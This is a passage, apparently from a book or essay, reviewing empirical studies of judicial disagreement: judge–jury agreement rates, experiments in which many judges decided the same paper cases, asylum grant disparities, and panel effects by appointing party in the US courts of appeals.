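Without hung juries, Kalven and Zeisel's agreement rate is 0.798, which gives an estimated accuracy *p* of 0.886, or about 89 per cent, for both judge and jury. The four-site data give 87 per cent. The equation has another solution, in which judge and jury are each wrong 89 per cent of the time and usually agree because they make the same error. Agreement rates alone can't rule this out, so Spencer chooses the higher accuracy estimate.

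The result is a ceiling only under two assumptions. The first is that judges are on average at least as accurate as juries. If juries were 10 percentage points more accurate than judges, the estimate for Kalven and Zeisel's juries would rise to 94 per cent, and if judges were 10 points more accurate, it would fall to 84. The second is that the mistakes of judge and jury are independent or tend to coincide, as when a lying witness deceives both. Shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy, so they would put the true figure below the ceiling.

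The assumption about judges is the shakier of the two. In a separate model of the four-site data, Spencer estimates that judges would have convicted 37 per cent of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 2 per cent of the guilty, while juries convicted 25 per cent of the first group and acquitted 14 per cent of the second. Judges are slightly more accurate overall only because most defendants were guilty and the calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which criminal law does not. The margins of error are wide, and Spencer warns against applying the estimates beyond the cases in the study.

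A deeper problem is the premise that every case has a correct verdict. Spencer says a verdict may be correct because it matches what the defendant did, or because it properly applies the standard of proof to the evidence. In the second sense, the law can permit either verdict in some cases, and Spencer concedes that the reasonable-doubt standard is subjective in application. When a judge and jury disagree in such a case, neither has made an error. If 12 of the 20 disagreements were like this, only 8 mistakes would remain to divide between judges and juries, and the juries' minimum would fall from 10 mistakes in 100 trials to 4.

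### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about law

When a man on trial for hitting someone outside a bar pleads self-defence, the judge and jury may disagree about who swung first, which is a question of fact. They may agree that the other man did, but disagree about whether hitting back was reasonable. Or the jury may think the law of self-defence is too narrow and acquit in spite of it. The judge and jury are unlikely to disagree about what that law is, because the judge explains it to the jury before it deliberates.

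The design therefore excludes most disagreement about what legal texts mean. Kalven and Zeisel's list of reasons for disagreement does not include judges and juries reading a statute differently. Even the jury's sentiments about the law are mostly objections to a rule whose meaning is plain. A jury could still misunderstand the judge's instructions, but in *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations*, a study of fifty real civil juries, Diamond, Murphy and Rose (2012) dispute the common belief that jurors either ignore the law or are hopelessly confused by it.

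Much of the disagreement was about how strong the evidence was. In the four-site study, the judge and the jury rated the evidence the same (weak, medium or strong) only 56 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.22. A statute can specify exactly what follows from each version of the facts and still leave the verdict uncertain, because nobody knows which version is true.

Legal wording has its clearest effect in the standard of proof. Eisenberg and colleagues found that judges were more likely than juries to convict, even after allowing for how strong each thought the evidence was, with a difference of at least 12 per cent in the probability of conviction. "Beyond reasonable doubt" does not specify how much doubt is reasonable, and judges and juries seem to set different thresholds. If both thresholds are lawful, some verdicts depend on whether a judge or a jury decides the case, even though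 everyone accepts the same statement of the law.

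## The same case put before different judges

When a judge and a jury disagree, they may have believed different witnesses. Researchers can remove that source of disagreement by giving many judges the same written facts. The first researchers to do this with a large group of American judges studied sentencing, where guilt was already settled and the judge had only to choose the punishment.

### Fifty judges sentence the same offenders

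*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge 1974) describes an experiment in which fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced offenders on paper in the spring of 1974. The judges decided about thirty cases each, roughly as many as they normally handled in half a year. They worked from presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the crime and the offender's background. The first twenty reports came from real cases, with names, places and dates changed. The probation offices that supplied them looked for cases that judges wouldn't find unusual. Judges did not receive reports on offenders they had sentenced in the real case.

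| Offence | Most severe sentence | Median sentence | Least severe sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extortion and related crimes | 20 years and $65,000 | 10 years and $50,000 | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years and $5,000 | 10 years | 5 years |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years | 3 years | 4 years' probation |
| Illegal entry | 3 years | 3 months, then probation | suspended if the offender left the US |
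| Firearms | 1 year | 1 month, then probation | 6 months' probation |

The widest gap between sentences was seventeen years, in the extortion case. In both that case and the bank robbery, at least six judges chose 15 years or more and at least six chose 5 years or less, so a few unusual judges don't explain the spread. In 16 of the 20 cases the judges disagreed on whether to send the offender to prison. In the firearms case, more than half of the 44 judges chose prison and at least 12 did not, so two of them picked at random would have disagreed between 41 and 51 per cent of the time. Parole would have reduced some of the differences, since the sentences in the extortion case made the offender eligible for release after anything from one year to six years and eight months. But parole would not have removed the difference between going to prison and getting probation.

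Partridge and Eldridge looked for an explanation of the disagreement and mostly failed to find one. The 32 judges who had been on the bench since before 1969 disagreed about as much as the rest. Differences between districts were small compared with those between judges in the same district. Ten judges from the Eastern District of New York, working alone for the experiment, gave ten different sentences in the extortion case, with prison terms from 5 to 15 years. Judges in that district normally discussed each sentence with two colleagues before passing it, a habit that might have been expected to bring their views closer together.

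Nearly every judge in the study was harsher than most colleagues in some cases and more lenient in others. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, later pointed out that some of the judges treated drug traffickers leniently and white-collar offenders harshly, while others did the reverse.

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) compared how federal judges across the country would sentence the same cases, and examined how particular features of a case affected the sentence. A report by Brian Forst and Charles Wellford from the same year, cited in the Sentencing Commission's review, also found significant differences between judges.

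### Binding and advisory guidelines

Such studies of disparity between judges were a large part of the reason for the federal sentencing guidelines, as Fischman notes. The guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, required judges to sentence within a narrow range and let them depart from it only for limited reasons. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory.

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, has compared federal judges' sentences since that change. *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations*, which covers hundreds of thousands of court records from fiscal years 2007 to 2011, concluded that the guidelines had "not been entirely successful" in curbing large differences between judges. *The Impact of the Identity of the Judge on Sentencing* (2021), which uses data up to December 2020, found that judges' sentences differed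 widely in some courthouses and were largely similar in others. Neither report establishes the effect of the 2005 ruling, because that would require the same comparison for the years when the guidelines were binding.

Comparisons of judges' average sentences can also miss disagreement that an experiment would reveal. Suppose one judge gives drug traffickers two years and fraudsters four, and a colleague does the opposite. If each sentences as many traffickers as fraudsters, both average three years, but they would disagree by two years about every offender. The 1974 results suggest that this is a real problem, since most judges in that study were neither generally severe nor generally lenient.

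### Asylum decisions

Researchers have compared the decisions of individual judges since at least 1919, the date of the earliest criminal study Fischman lists. In 2007, Refugee Roulette, by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared adjudicators' decisions on US asylum claims. Fischman counts it among many studies that document substantial disparities between adjudicators.

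Asylum cases suit the method well because the outcome is usually a plain grant or refusal, and every applicant must meet the same legal definition of a refugee. Where the court assigns claims at random, we can learn more from a wide gap between two judges' grant rates than from a narrow one. By Fischman's formula, judges who grant 40 and 45 per cent of claims could disagree in anywhere from 5 to 85 per cent of cases, a range too wide to be of much use. Judges who grant 10 and 70 per cent must disagree in between 60 and 80 per cent of cases.

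Fischman has a method for finding the possible combinations of indeterminacy and error, which he applies to asylum decisions in New York. He has to assume that judges' rulings don't influence one another as precedents would, which he thinks is reasonable for many administrative tribunals. The figures could also be distorted if applicants assigned to a strict judge tend to abandon their claims.

### A war-crimes appeal

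Grant rates do not show why judges decided as they did. To find out, a researcher can change one feature of a case and keep everything else the same. Spamann and Klöhn did this in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal before the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia.

The defendant was the most senior officer in the army of a country neighbouring Bosnia. He had organised supplies of ammunition and fuel for an armed group in Bosnia and kept its officers on his army's payroll, knowing that the group was committing atrocities against civilians. The tribunal's statute punishes "aiding and abetting" but doesn't define it. Both sides accepted that he had not specifically directed his help at the crimes and that he must be acquitted if the law required this, so the judges had one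 legal question to answer. They had about fifty minutes to read the briefs, consult the other documents, decide and write a short explanation.

The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Each judge received one of two recent decisions of the same tribunal. Vasiljević described aiding and abetting as "specifically directed" assistance, while Šainović held that specific direction was not required. Both precedents were deliberately weak. Vasiljević mentioned the requirement while explaining a different form of liability, and Šainović concerned an officer who had helped members of his own army. The defendant was either Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later worked on reconciliation, or Vuković, a Serb who had said that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question.

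The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld Vuković's conviction about 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. Law professors whom the researchers surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) later also found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries.

Spamann and Klöhn's online appendix reproduces the judges' explanations, which show how easily they avoided following the precedents. Of the nine judges who mentioned Vasiljević, seven declined to follow it, and several dismissed the crucial passage as a remark that was not needed for the decision. Six of the judges who had Horvat's file with Šainović mentioned that decision, and they split evenly over whether to follow it. One said that Šainović was persuasive even if the relevant passage was only a remark of that kind, although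 other judges had used this objection against Vasiljević. This contrast is a small illustration of Llewellyn's claim that a judge in a doubtful case has authority available for either side.

The explanations can also be used to measure disagreement directly, because some judges had exactly the same file. Eleven had the file that paired Horvat with Šainović. Four voted to uphold the conviction and seven to overturn it, so two of them picked at random would have disagreed 51 per cent of the time, about as often as if each had decided by tossing a coin.

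Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. One of those seven judges had evidently pressed the wrong button, since the judge's written explanation was an argument for upholding the conviction. At least two other judges in the experiment seem to have done the same. Another judge, who had Vuković's file, said that the statute required specific direction but upheld the conviction, even though the prosecution had conceded that the defendant must be acquitted on that reading. Two judges rejected a defence of superior orders that the defendant hadn't raised.

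With only about fifteen judges for each defendant, every vote moves the rate for that defendant by six or seven points, so a few judges pressing the wrong button would matter. The 45-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent. The two men also differed in nationality, remorse and later career all at once, so the experiment can't identify what hurt Vuković. And because weak precedents are the least likely to constrain anyone, the result does not show that judges would ignore a binding decision on identical facts.

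The result may also be specific to experienced judges. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), 91 students at elite US law schools decided the same appeal. They responded to the law and not to the defendant, the opposite of what the judges did. GPT-4o responded as the students did when Posner and Saran gave it the case in *Judge AI* (2025).

Other evidence suggests that professional training protects judges from some kinds of bias. *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?* reports an experiment with 253 sitting judges who were as divided as the public on issues such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. The judges' answers did not follow those divisions when they interpreted statutes, but the public's did. The two experiments are compatible, because a judge may be able to keep political opinions out of statutory interpretation and still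 find it harder to acquit a defendant who gloats about the dead.

### A car accident under a rule or a standard

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary legal question. A car accident had happened in one state, Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other. The judges had to choose which state's law governed the claim, which affected whether a cap on damages applied. Like the judges in the war-crimes experiment, they had fifty minutes and realistic materials.

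Here the researchers varied the kind of law as well as the facts. Some judges sat in Wyoming, which has a *rule* that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. The others sat in South Dakota, which has a *standard* that requires the judge to weigh several connections and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Spamann and Klerman explain that critics of such standards, including the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer, predict that open-ended tests will let judges decide in biased ways. To test this, the researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party.

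About 77 per cent of the judges in Wyoming followed the rule, compared with fewer than 50 per cent in South Dakota, according to a published summary of Klerman and Spamann (2024), the journal version. The researchers found no evidence that sympathy affected the outcome, unlike in the war-crimes appeal. Perhaps sympathy matters less in a claim over a road accident than in a trial for mass murder, or perhaps the invented drivers weren't different enough.

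The Wyoming result is striking because the question was about as determinate as legal questions get. If the rule had only one correct application here, about 23 per cent of the judges were wrong. Two judges deciding at those rates would both be right 59 per cent of the time, disagree 35 per cent of the time and both be wrong 5 or 6 per cent of the time. The 2021 draft by Klerman and Spamann also reports that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a 2026 lecture by Eric Posner, reports that human judges given this problem occasionally made factual or legal errors.

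Sixty-one judges is still a small sample. If about thirty had the Wyoming version, the margin of error around 77 per cent is roughly 15 points either way. In 2021 the researchers claimed weak evidence that the law mattered and stronger evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but in the published abstract they claim "at best weak evidence" for either. With eight versions of the case and 61 judges, even a difference between 77 per cent and something below 50 is not enough to support a confident conclusion. The lack of a clear effect in this study also doesn't show that the law has no effect.

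### Whether paper cases are realistic enough

Partridge and Eldridge addressed the complaint that paper cases are unrealistic, and their answers have held up fairly well. They conceded that a judge who meets the offender might well give a different sentence, but saw little reason to think that a meeting would make severe judges more lenient and lenient judges more severe. They worried more that judges who know nobody will go to prison may think less carefully and indulge their inclinations more freely. If so, experienced judges might agree more about familiar offences, because they could draw on sentences they had actually passed. Partridge and Eldridge checked eight such cases and found much the same spread.

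The experiment may have understated disagreement in one respect. All fifty judges read the same report by the same fictitious probation officer, whereas in practice two officers might describe the same offender differently.

Time pressure is a better objection to the war-crimes experiment. One judge wrote that there was not enough time to form a judgment. Another deferred to the trial court for lack of time, adding that a normal period of review might have led to a completely different outcome. But the judges had written arguments from both sides and had to give reasons. Those reasons were no safeguard against the influence of the defendant's characteristics, because they barely mentioned them. Spamann and Klöhn say that the explanations didn't refer to these characteristics, though one judge alluded to "whatever remorse" Horvat had expressed after the war.

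Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that we are likely to learn about real courts only from fairly realistic experiments with real judges. They also warn against inferring the influence of law from studies of bias. If sympathy and politics explain only some of the variation in decisions, the rest might be due to law or to other influences that nobody has measured. The obvious remedy is to vary the law itself, but few experiments do this, and in an earlier draft Holste and Spamann called the effect of law in them "puzzlingly weak".

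Studies of real cases help answer the objection that the experiments are unrealistic. They show that judges in the same courthouse differ in the sentences they give, so the disagreement in the experiments is unlikely to arise only because the cases were hypothetical.

### Discretion that the law grants openly

The judges who sentenced the extortionist to three years and to twenty were probably both acting lawfully, because Congress had set broad limits and left the choice within them to the judge. The only 1974 answers we can confidently call errors are the few unlawful sentences that Partridge and Eldridge left out of their rankings. The rest of the spread shows how differently judges used discretion they undoubtedly had. It is evidence of indeterminacy, but only of a kind that is already clear from the statute.

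The question in the war-crimes appeal was meant to have one answer. The statute did not leave each judge to choose a definition of aiding and abetting, and both briefs argued that the law already supplied one. When a question has one answer, a judge cannot accept a colleague's opposite decision as lawful. A judge who sentences a defendant to ten years can accept that a colleague was entitled to give him five, but a judge who holds that aiding and abetting does not require specific direction must think that a colleague who acquits Horvat for lack of it has misread the law.

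The law may still not have settled the question. One judge who overturned Horvat's conviction found enough disagreement in the case law to conclude that "the question is an open one". The judge then decided it on policy grounds, reasoning that the opposite answer would come close to imposing strict liability for waging war. Hart thought judges must do roughly this when legal rules don't determine an answer. Other judges thought that the statute or the case law gave a clear answer, and some of them reached opposite conclusions. So even judges who had read the same materials differed over whether they had a choice, and we can't tell from their votes alone which of them was right.

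A standard such as "most significant relationship" is harder to classify. Applying it plainly takes judgment, and a legislature or court that adopts it must expect some variation. But the judge has to decide which state's connection is the most significant and is not free to choose either state. Two South Dakota judges who reach different answers can each think the other is mistaken, although neither may be able to prove it.

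The distinction also affects what the losing party can complain about. If the law required a different result, the decision was wrong however others were treated, but if the law allowed a choice, the loser can complain only of unequal treatment, as when a more lenient judge gives an equally culpable offender half the sentence. Fischman notes that some philosophers think such a discrepancy is not unjust in itself and is only a sign that one of the two sentences was not determined according to law. That view doesn't seem to fit cases where the statute allowed both sentences.

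The sentencing guidelines changed whether some of these disagreements involved legal error. While the guidelines were binding, a judge who went outside the range without a permitted reason made a legal error. Since they stopped being binding in 2005, the same sentence may be lawful. If judges had kept passing the same sentences after that change, they would have disagreed as often but made fewer legal errors.

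## Political appointment and panel composition in the US courts of appeals

Researchers have found that the party of the president who appointed a judge predicts some decisions in the US federal courts of appeals, whereas no general characteristic of the judges explained the spread of sentences in the 1974 experiment. Twelve regional courts of appeals, each covering a *circuit*, review the decisions of federal trial courts and agencies. Three judges normally hear an appeal and decide it by majority vote. The Supreme Court takes so few cases that their decision is usually final.

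### Panels drawn by lot

No statute prescribes how the circuits form their panels, but each uses a procedure that resembles a random draw (Kastellec 2011, *Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time*). Within a circuit, researchers can therefore compare the rulings of panels of three Republican appointees with those of panels of three Democratic appointees, just as they compare the grant rates of individual judges.

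A 2007 case illustrates how much the draw of judges may matter. In June a Fourth Circuit panel ruled two to one that the government could not indefinitely imprison a legal resident it suspected of being an enemy combatant. President Clinton had appointed both judges in the majority, and President George W. Bush had appointed the dissenter. The circuit was evenly split between the parties' appointees, so a different draw could well have produced the opposite ruling. Two months later the full court voted to set the decision aside and rehear the case.

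Random assignment of judges to panels has limits as an experiment. A circuit with many Democratic appointees has more all-Democratic panels, and it may also receive different cases, because litigants have some choice about where to sue. Nationwide comparisons can therefore mix the effect of the panel with the effect of the circuit. Judges are also not randomly assigned to political parties, so a gap between Democratic and Republican appointees may come from their politics or from some other difference, such as how they read statutes or how readily they overrule a trial judge.

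### Party and colleagues in contested cases

In their 2004 article *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman tested three hypotheses about politically contested cases: that judges' votes follow the party of the appointing president, that this tendency weakens when a judge sits with two appointees of the other party (*ideological dampening*), and that it strengthens when all three judges are appointees of the same party (*ideological amplification*).

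They collected published decisions in thirteen areas of law and coded each judge's vote as liberal or conservative by a simple rule. In discrimination cases, a vote to give the plaintiff any relief at all was liberal, and so was a vote to give a criminal defendant any relief. In abortion cases, a vote that supported the pro-life side in any respect was conservative. A judge who ordered a minor correction to a sentence therefore counted the same as one who would have thrown out the conviction. (They report 4,958 cases, but this seems to count 470 sexual harassment cases twice, since they also describe those as a subset of the sex discrimination cases.)

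On average, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51 per cent of the time and Republican appointees 38 per cent, a gap of 13 percentage points. These figures vary widely between areas of law. The table gives the percentage of liberal votes or rulings in nine areas.

| Area | Republican appointees' votes | Democratic appointees' votes | All-Republican panels | All-Democratic panels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
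| Affirmative action | 48 | 74 | 37 | 85 |
| Sex discrimination | 35 | 51 | 31 | 75 |
| Disability discrimination | 26 | 43 | 18 | 50 |
| Industry challenges to environmental rules | 46 | 64 | 27 | 72 |
| Abortion | 49 | 70 | 53 | 78 |
| Capital punishment | 20 | 42 | 18 | 33 |
| Criminal appeals | 33 | 36 | 31 | 34 |
| Property owners' claims of a "taking" | 23 | 20 | 26 | 25 |
| Limits on Congress's power over commerce | 95 | 99 | 97 | 100 |

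In the last three areas, party made little or no difference. This was surprising for criminal appeals, because the researchers had picked three circuits with a reputation for ideological division. They offer two explanations and concede that their data can't separate them. Precedent may have settled most of these cases, or the law may have left room for choice and appointees of both parties happened to want the same thing. The first explanation is plausible for the commerce cases, since the Supreme Court had signalled for decades that courts should rarely strike down the kind of statute challenged in them. In criminal appeals, most defendants don't pay for the appeal, so they appeal even when the law is plainly against them. The selection of disputes therefore does much less to fill the courts with close cases than it does in other areas.

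In the other ten areas, a judge's vote also depended on who else was on the panel, which researchers call a *panel effect*. Sunstein and colleagues report the following percentages of liberal votes.

| | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republican appointee | 30 | 35 | 44 |
| Democratic appointee | 45 | 51 | 63 |

A Democratic appointee sitting with two Republicans voted almost exactly like a Republican appointee sitting with two Democrats. In abortion and capital punishment cases, however, colleagues had little effect on a judge's vote. Democratic appointees cast pro-choice votes 68 per cent of the time with two Republican colleagues and 73 per cent with two Democratic ones. The researchers suspect that judges' convictions on these subjects are too strong for colleagues to shift.

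Majority voting would widen the gap between one-party panels even if no judge influenced another. If three judges each vote liberal independently with probability *p*, their panel rules liberal with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. In the areas where panel composition mattered, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 50 per cent of the time and Republican appointees 34 per cent. If they had voted independently at those rates, all-Democratic panels would have ruled liberal 50 per cent of the time and all-Republican panels 27 per cent, a gap of 23 points. The actual gap was 35 points. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how these judges would vote alone, but it suggests that like-minded judges move one another further in the direction they already lean.

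The researchers' 2006 book, *Are Judges Political?*, extended the work to more than 6,000 cases in more than twenty areas of law. According to Kastellec, the book found a 26-point gap between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels, close to the 27 points in the article.

### Why a colleague's presence changes votes

Two judges of the same party can outvote the third, so it is puzzling that the third influences them. One explanation is that the third judge raises arguments the other two might overlook. Three Republican appointees who are inclined to strike down an environmental rule will think of many reasons to do it and few reasons not to. A Democratic colleague will raise the reasons against. Sunstein and colleagues think this is the most convincing account of why one-party panels go to extremes, and they point to experiments in which groups of like-minded people become more extreme after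 discussion. Lawyers for both sides also present arguments, but they do so before every panel, so their arguments can't explain a difference between panels.

Another explanation is that the lone judge from the other party is a potential whistle-blower, who can threaten to expose a majority that departs from binding precedent. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller tested this in the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal agencies. Under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision, then in force, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. According to Sunstein and colleagues' summary of the study, panels with a Republican majority upheld agency decisions that ran against the majority's politics 62 per cent of the time if the third judge was a Democratic appointee, but only 33 per cent of the time if all three were Republican appointees. On this account,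 panel effects arise partly because one judge prevents the other two from making a legal error.

The majority's effect on the outnumbered judge has a more mundane explanation. A dissent takes time to write, seldom changes the result and may annoy colleagues with whom the judge will work for years. Sunstein and colleagues use the term "collegial concurrence" for a vote cast with the majority for such reasons, or because the other two judges' agreement seems to be evidence that they are right. The reason for the vote affects what we can infer from it about the law, because a judge whom colleagues have persuaded now thinks that the law requires, or at least permits, the majority's result, while a judge who only wanted to avoid writing a dissent may still think the majority wrong.

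Another 2011 article, Kastellec's *Hierarchical and Collegial Politics on the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, tests whether a lone judge's influence comes from the panel itself or from the courts above it. If majorities give way because they fear reversal, the lone judge should have most influence when the higher courts would take that judge's side. A panel can be reversed by the whole circuit sitting together (*en banc*) or by the Supreme Court. Between 1986 and 2005 the Supreme Court was fairly conservative, so it would tend to side with a lone Republican appointee but not a lone Democratic one, while control of the circuits varied. Kastellec analysed 2,100 cases from areas in which the 2006 book had found panel effects, and estimated how often judges in the majority party on a panel voted liberal.

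| Panel majority | Circuit majority | No judge from the other party | One judge from the other party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republican | Republican | 27% | 34% |
| Republican | Democratic | 35% | 35% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 62% | 52% |
| Democratic | Republican | 67% | 48% |

The largest shift, 19 points, occurred where both higher courts leaned towards the lone judge, as the theory predicts. But Republican majorities in Republican circuits also shifted by about 7 points when a Democratic appointee joined them, although neither higher court was likely to support that judge. Fear of reversal can't explain this, so Kastellec concludes that something inside the panel, such as argument among the judges or the nuisance of a dissent, also influences the majority.

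The evidence for the influence of higher courts is weaker than it looks in the table. The extra shift among Democratic majorities in Republican circuits is barely statistically significant in a one-sided test, and it is not significant in one of Kastellec's alternative models. The apparent absence of any shift among Republican majorities in Democratic circuits is also uncertain, because the margin of error includes an effect as large as the one in Republican circuits.

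### A fairly recent pattern

These studies mostly cover cases from the 1980s onwards. Kastellec's article on voting over time used a random sample of published decisions on all subjects from 1961 to 2002, about 11,500 of which had a clearly liberal or conservative outcome. All-Republican and all-Democratic panels did not consistently differ until the mid-1980s. Between 1981 and 1985, both issued liberal rulings in roughly 45 per cent of cases. By 2000 to 2002, the rate was 52 per cent for all-Democratic panels and 29 per cent for all-Republican panels. Panel effects appeared at about the same time as this gap, mainly among Democratic appointees. From 2000 to 2002, a Republican appointee on a majority-Democratic panel lowered the rate of liberal rulings by an estimated 17 percentage points.

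Kastellec suggests that the change is connected with presidents giving more weight to ideology when choosing judges and with growing polarisation in Congress. If so, the party gap reflects who sits on the courts as much as how much the law leaves open. American law is unlikely to have become far less determinate in fifteen years. Judges may have had just as much room for choice in 1983 but used it in similar ways, or they may have disagreed along lines other than party.

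Since 1954, 70 to 80 per cent of panels have usually had at least one appointee of each party, because the White House has changed hands often enough to keep the courts mixed. Before that, one party's long hold on the presidency could produce a one-party court. From 1945 to 1953, for example, every judge on the Ninth Circuit was a Democratic appointee.

### Dissent rates and dissent aversion

Since the judges on a panel hear the same case, the obvious measure of their disagreement is how often one of them dissents. Epstein, Landes and Posner report in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011) that the dissent rate was 2.6 per cent in appeals that the courts of appeals decided on the merits, and 7.8 per cent in a random sample of 1,025 published opinions from 1989 to 1991. In a sample of three Supreme Court terms, at least one justice dissented in 62 per cent of cases. If judges dissented whenever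 they disagreed, the lower figures would imply that appeal judges agree in nearly all cases.

Epstein and two colleagues, including Richard Posner, then a judge on the Seventh Circuit, argue that the figures reflect *dissent aversion*, which sometimes leads judges not to dissent even when they disagree with the decision. In their account, judges weigh the burdens of dissenting against the benefits. An appeals judge already writes about 54 signed opinions a year, compared with eight to ten majority opinions for a Supreme Court justice. A dissent makes the majority's opinion about 20 per cent longer, as its writer tries to answer the criticism, and this causes resentment. The dissenter gains little, since other judges rarely cite dissents and the Supreme Court seldom takes up the case.

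If this is right, judges should dissent less when their caseload is heavier and in small circuits, where the same judges often sit together. They should dissent more in circuits whose judges are ideologically further apart. Epstein and colleagues found all three patterns in the courts of appeals. Caseload and circuit size have nothing to do with how clear the law is, so two circuits could apply identical law, with judges who privately disagree equally often, and have different dissent rates because one is busier.

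The Supreme Court provides more direct evidence, because the justices cast preliminary votes before they publish an opinion. A study of the 1969 to 1985 terms, cited by Epstein and colleagues, found that at least one justice changed sides in 36.6 per cent of cases. Justice Byron White switched in 3.3 per cent of the cases where he started in the majority and 22.5 per cent of those where he started in the minority. He may have found majorities more persuasive, but it is at least as likely that he did not want to stand alone.

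In Sunstein and colleagues' data, Democratic appointees who sat with two Republican appointees voted liberal 45 per cent of the time, and their Republican colleagues did so 35 per cent of the time. They were voting in the same cases, so the Democratic appointee must have voted differently from each Republican colleague in at least 10 per cent of them. But judges on all-Democratic panels voted liberal 63 per cent of the time and judges on all-Republican panels 30 per cent, a difference of 33 points. Unless these two kinds of panel received very different cases, many judges who voted together on mixed panels would have voted differently from each other on panels made up only of their own party's appointees.

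A theory in which a judge's silence can mean disagreement is also limited, because it makes real agreement hard to recognise. Many appeals are surely so weak that all three judges readily reject them.

### Whether party matters in ordinary appeals

Two former chief judges of the D.C. Circuit, Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, long maintained that politics has little to do with most of the work of the courts of appeals. Edwards accepted that ideology may influence a Supreme Court justice's decisions, but thought that this seldom happened in the courts of appeals, where cases are more numerous and less controversial. One argument for this view is the high rate of unanimous decisions. Sunstein and colleagues took an intermediate position. They warned that their results came from areas of law chosen for their political content, and they expected appointees of the two parties to differ far less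 elsewhere.

Cohen (2025), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, tested that expectation on about 640,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, including cases without a published opinion. The panel's political make-up was associated with the outcome in categories that account for about 90 per cent of all cases. When one party seemed weaker, panels with more Democratic appointees were more likely to side with that party. In civil cases between parties of apparently equal power, these panels were more likely to overturn the lower court's decision.

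The second result is more interesting for the question of determinacy. A contract dispute between two companies has no obvious liberal side, so judges' political sympathies can't easily explain the result. Cohen (2024), a working paper, suggests that Democratic and Republican appointees may differ in how much deference they think a trial judge deserves. That is itself a legal question, governed by the standard of review. If the two groups apply the standard differently, the appointing party can influence a decision without any judge favouring a litigant.

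The 90 per cent figure is the share of cases in categories where party helps to predict the result. Party decides far fewer cases than that. In a dataset this large, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. If two groups of 320,000 decisions each had a reversal rate of about 20 per cent, a gap of only 0.2 percentage points would be significant. Cohen's result refutes the idea that party has no influence outside a few contested subjects, but it is compatible with Edwards's claim that the law controls most cases.

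It may also be compatible with the areas where Sunstein and colleagues found no party difference. In criminal appeals, Democratic appointees voted for defendants 36 per cent of the time and Republican appointees 33 per cent. The three-point gap was in the expected direction but too small to distinguish from chance in 1,176 cases, though a sample of several hundred thousand can reveal a gap of that size.

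### Objections to counting votes

Edwards and the legal scholar Michael Livermore criticize such studies in a 2009 article on the pitfalls of empirical research on appeal courts. They argue that the appointing president's party is a crude proxy for a judge's outlook, that research on published opinions leaves out unpublished ones, and that counting votes neglects the legal reasons for them.

The proxy is crude because presidents occasionally appoint judges from the other party, and each party's appointees include moderates. But random misclassification usually makes two groups look more alike than they are, so a better measure should tend to widen the gap. In the article on higher courts, Kastellec tried a finer scale based on the positions of the appointing president and the senators from the judge's home state. Among appointees of the same party, a judge's place on the scale didn't reliably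 predict votes. Either judges within each party vote fairly similarly or the finer scale isn't much better than the party label.

The objection about unpublished opinions is a reasonable criticism of the earlier studies. Sunstein and colleagues left these opinions out because they wanted difficult cases, and they acknowledged that including easy cases would shrink the measured effects of party and panel composition. Cohen's dataset includes unpublished opinions, so it avoids this problem. But it ends in 2020, so it covers only the first few years on the bench of President Trump's first-term appointees.

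Random assignment lets researchers establish that panels decide cases differently without judging the merits of any case. But this doesn't show that judges who voted differently were ignoring the law. They may have followed different theories of interpretation in good faith, and presidents of the two parties may prefer judges with different theories.

Kastellec's analysis includes one rough measure of legal merit, whether the court or agency below had reached a liberal decision. When it had, the odds that an appeal judge would vote liberally were more than three times as high. Adding a judge from the other party to the panel changed the odds much less, even in these politically contested areas. The lower decision may be a good guide to what the law requires, or appeal judges may be reluctant to overturn it, but either way party is far from a full explanation of their votes.

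### How often the draw changes the result

Sunstein and colleagues report that all-Republican panels ruled liberally in 34 per cent of cases, panels with one Democrat in 39 per cent, panels with two in 50 per cent and all-Democratic panels in 61 per cent. Fischman's formula for individual judges, applied to these panels, implies that an all-Republican and an all-Democratic panel would reach different results in between 27 and 95 per cent of cases.

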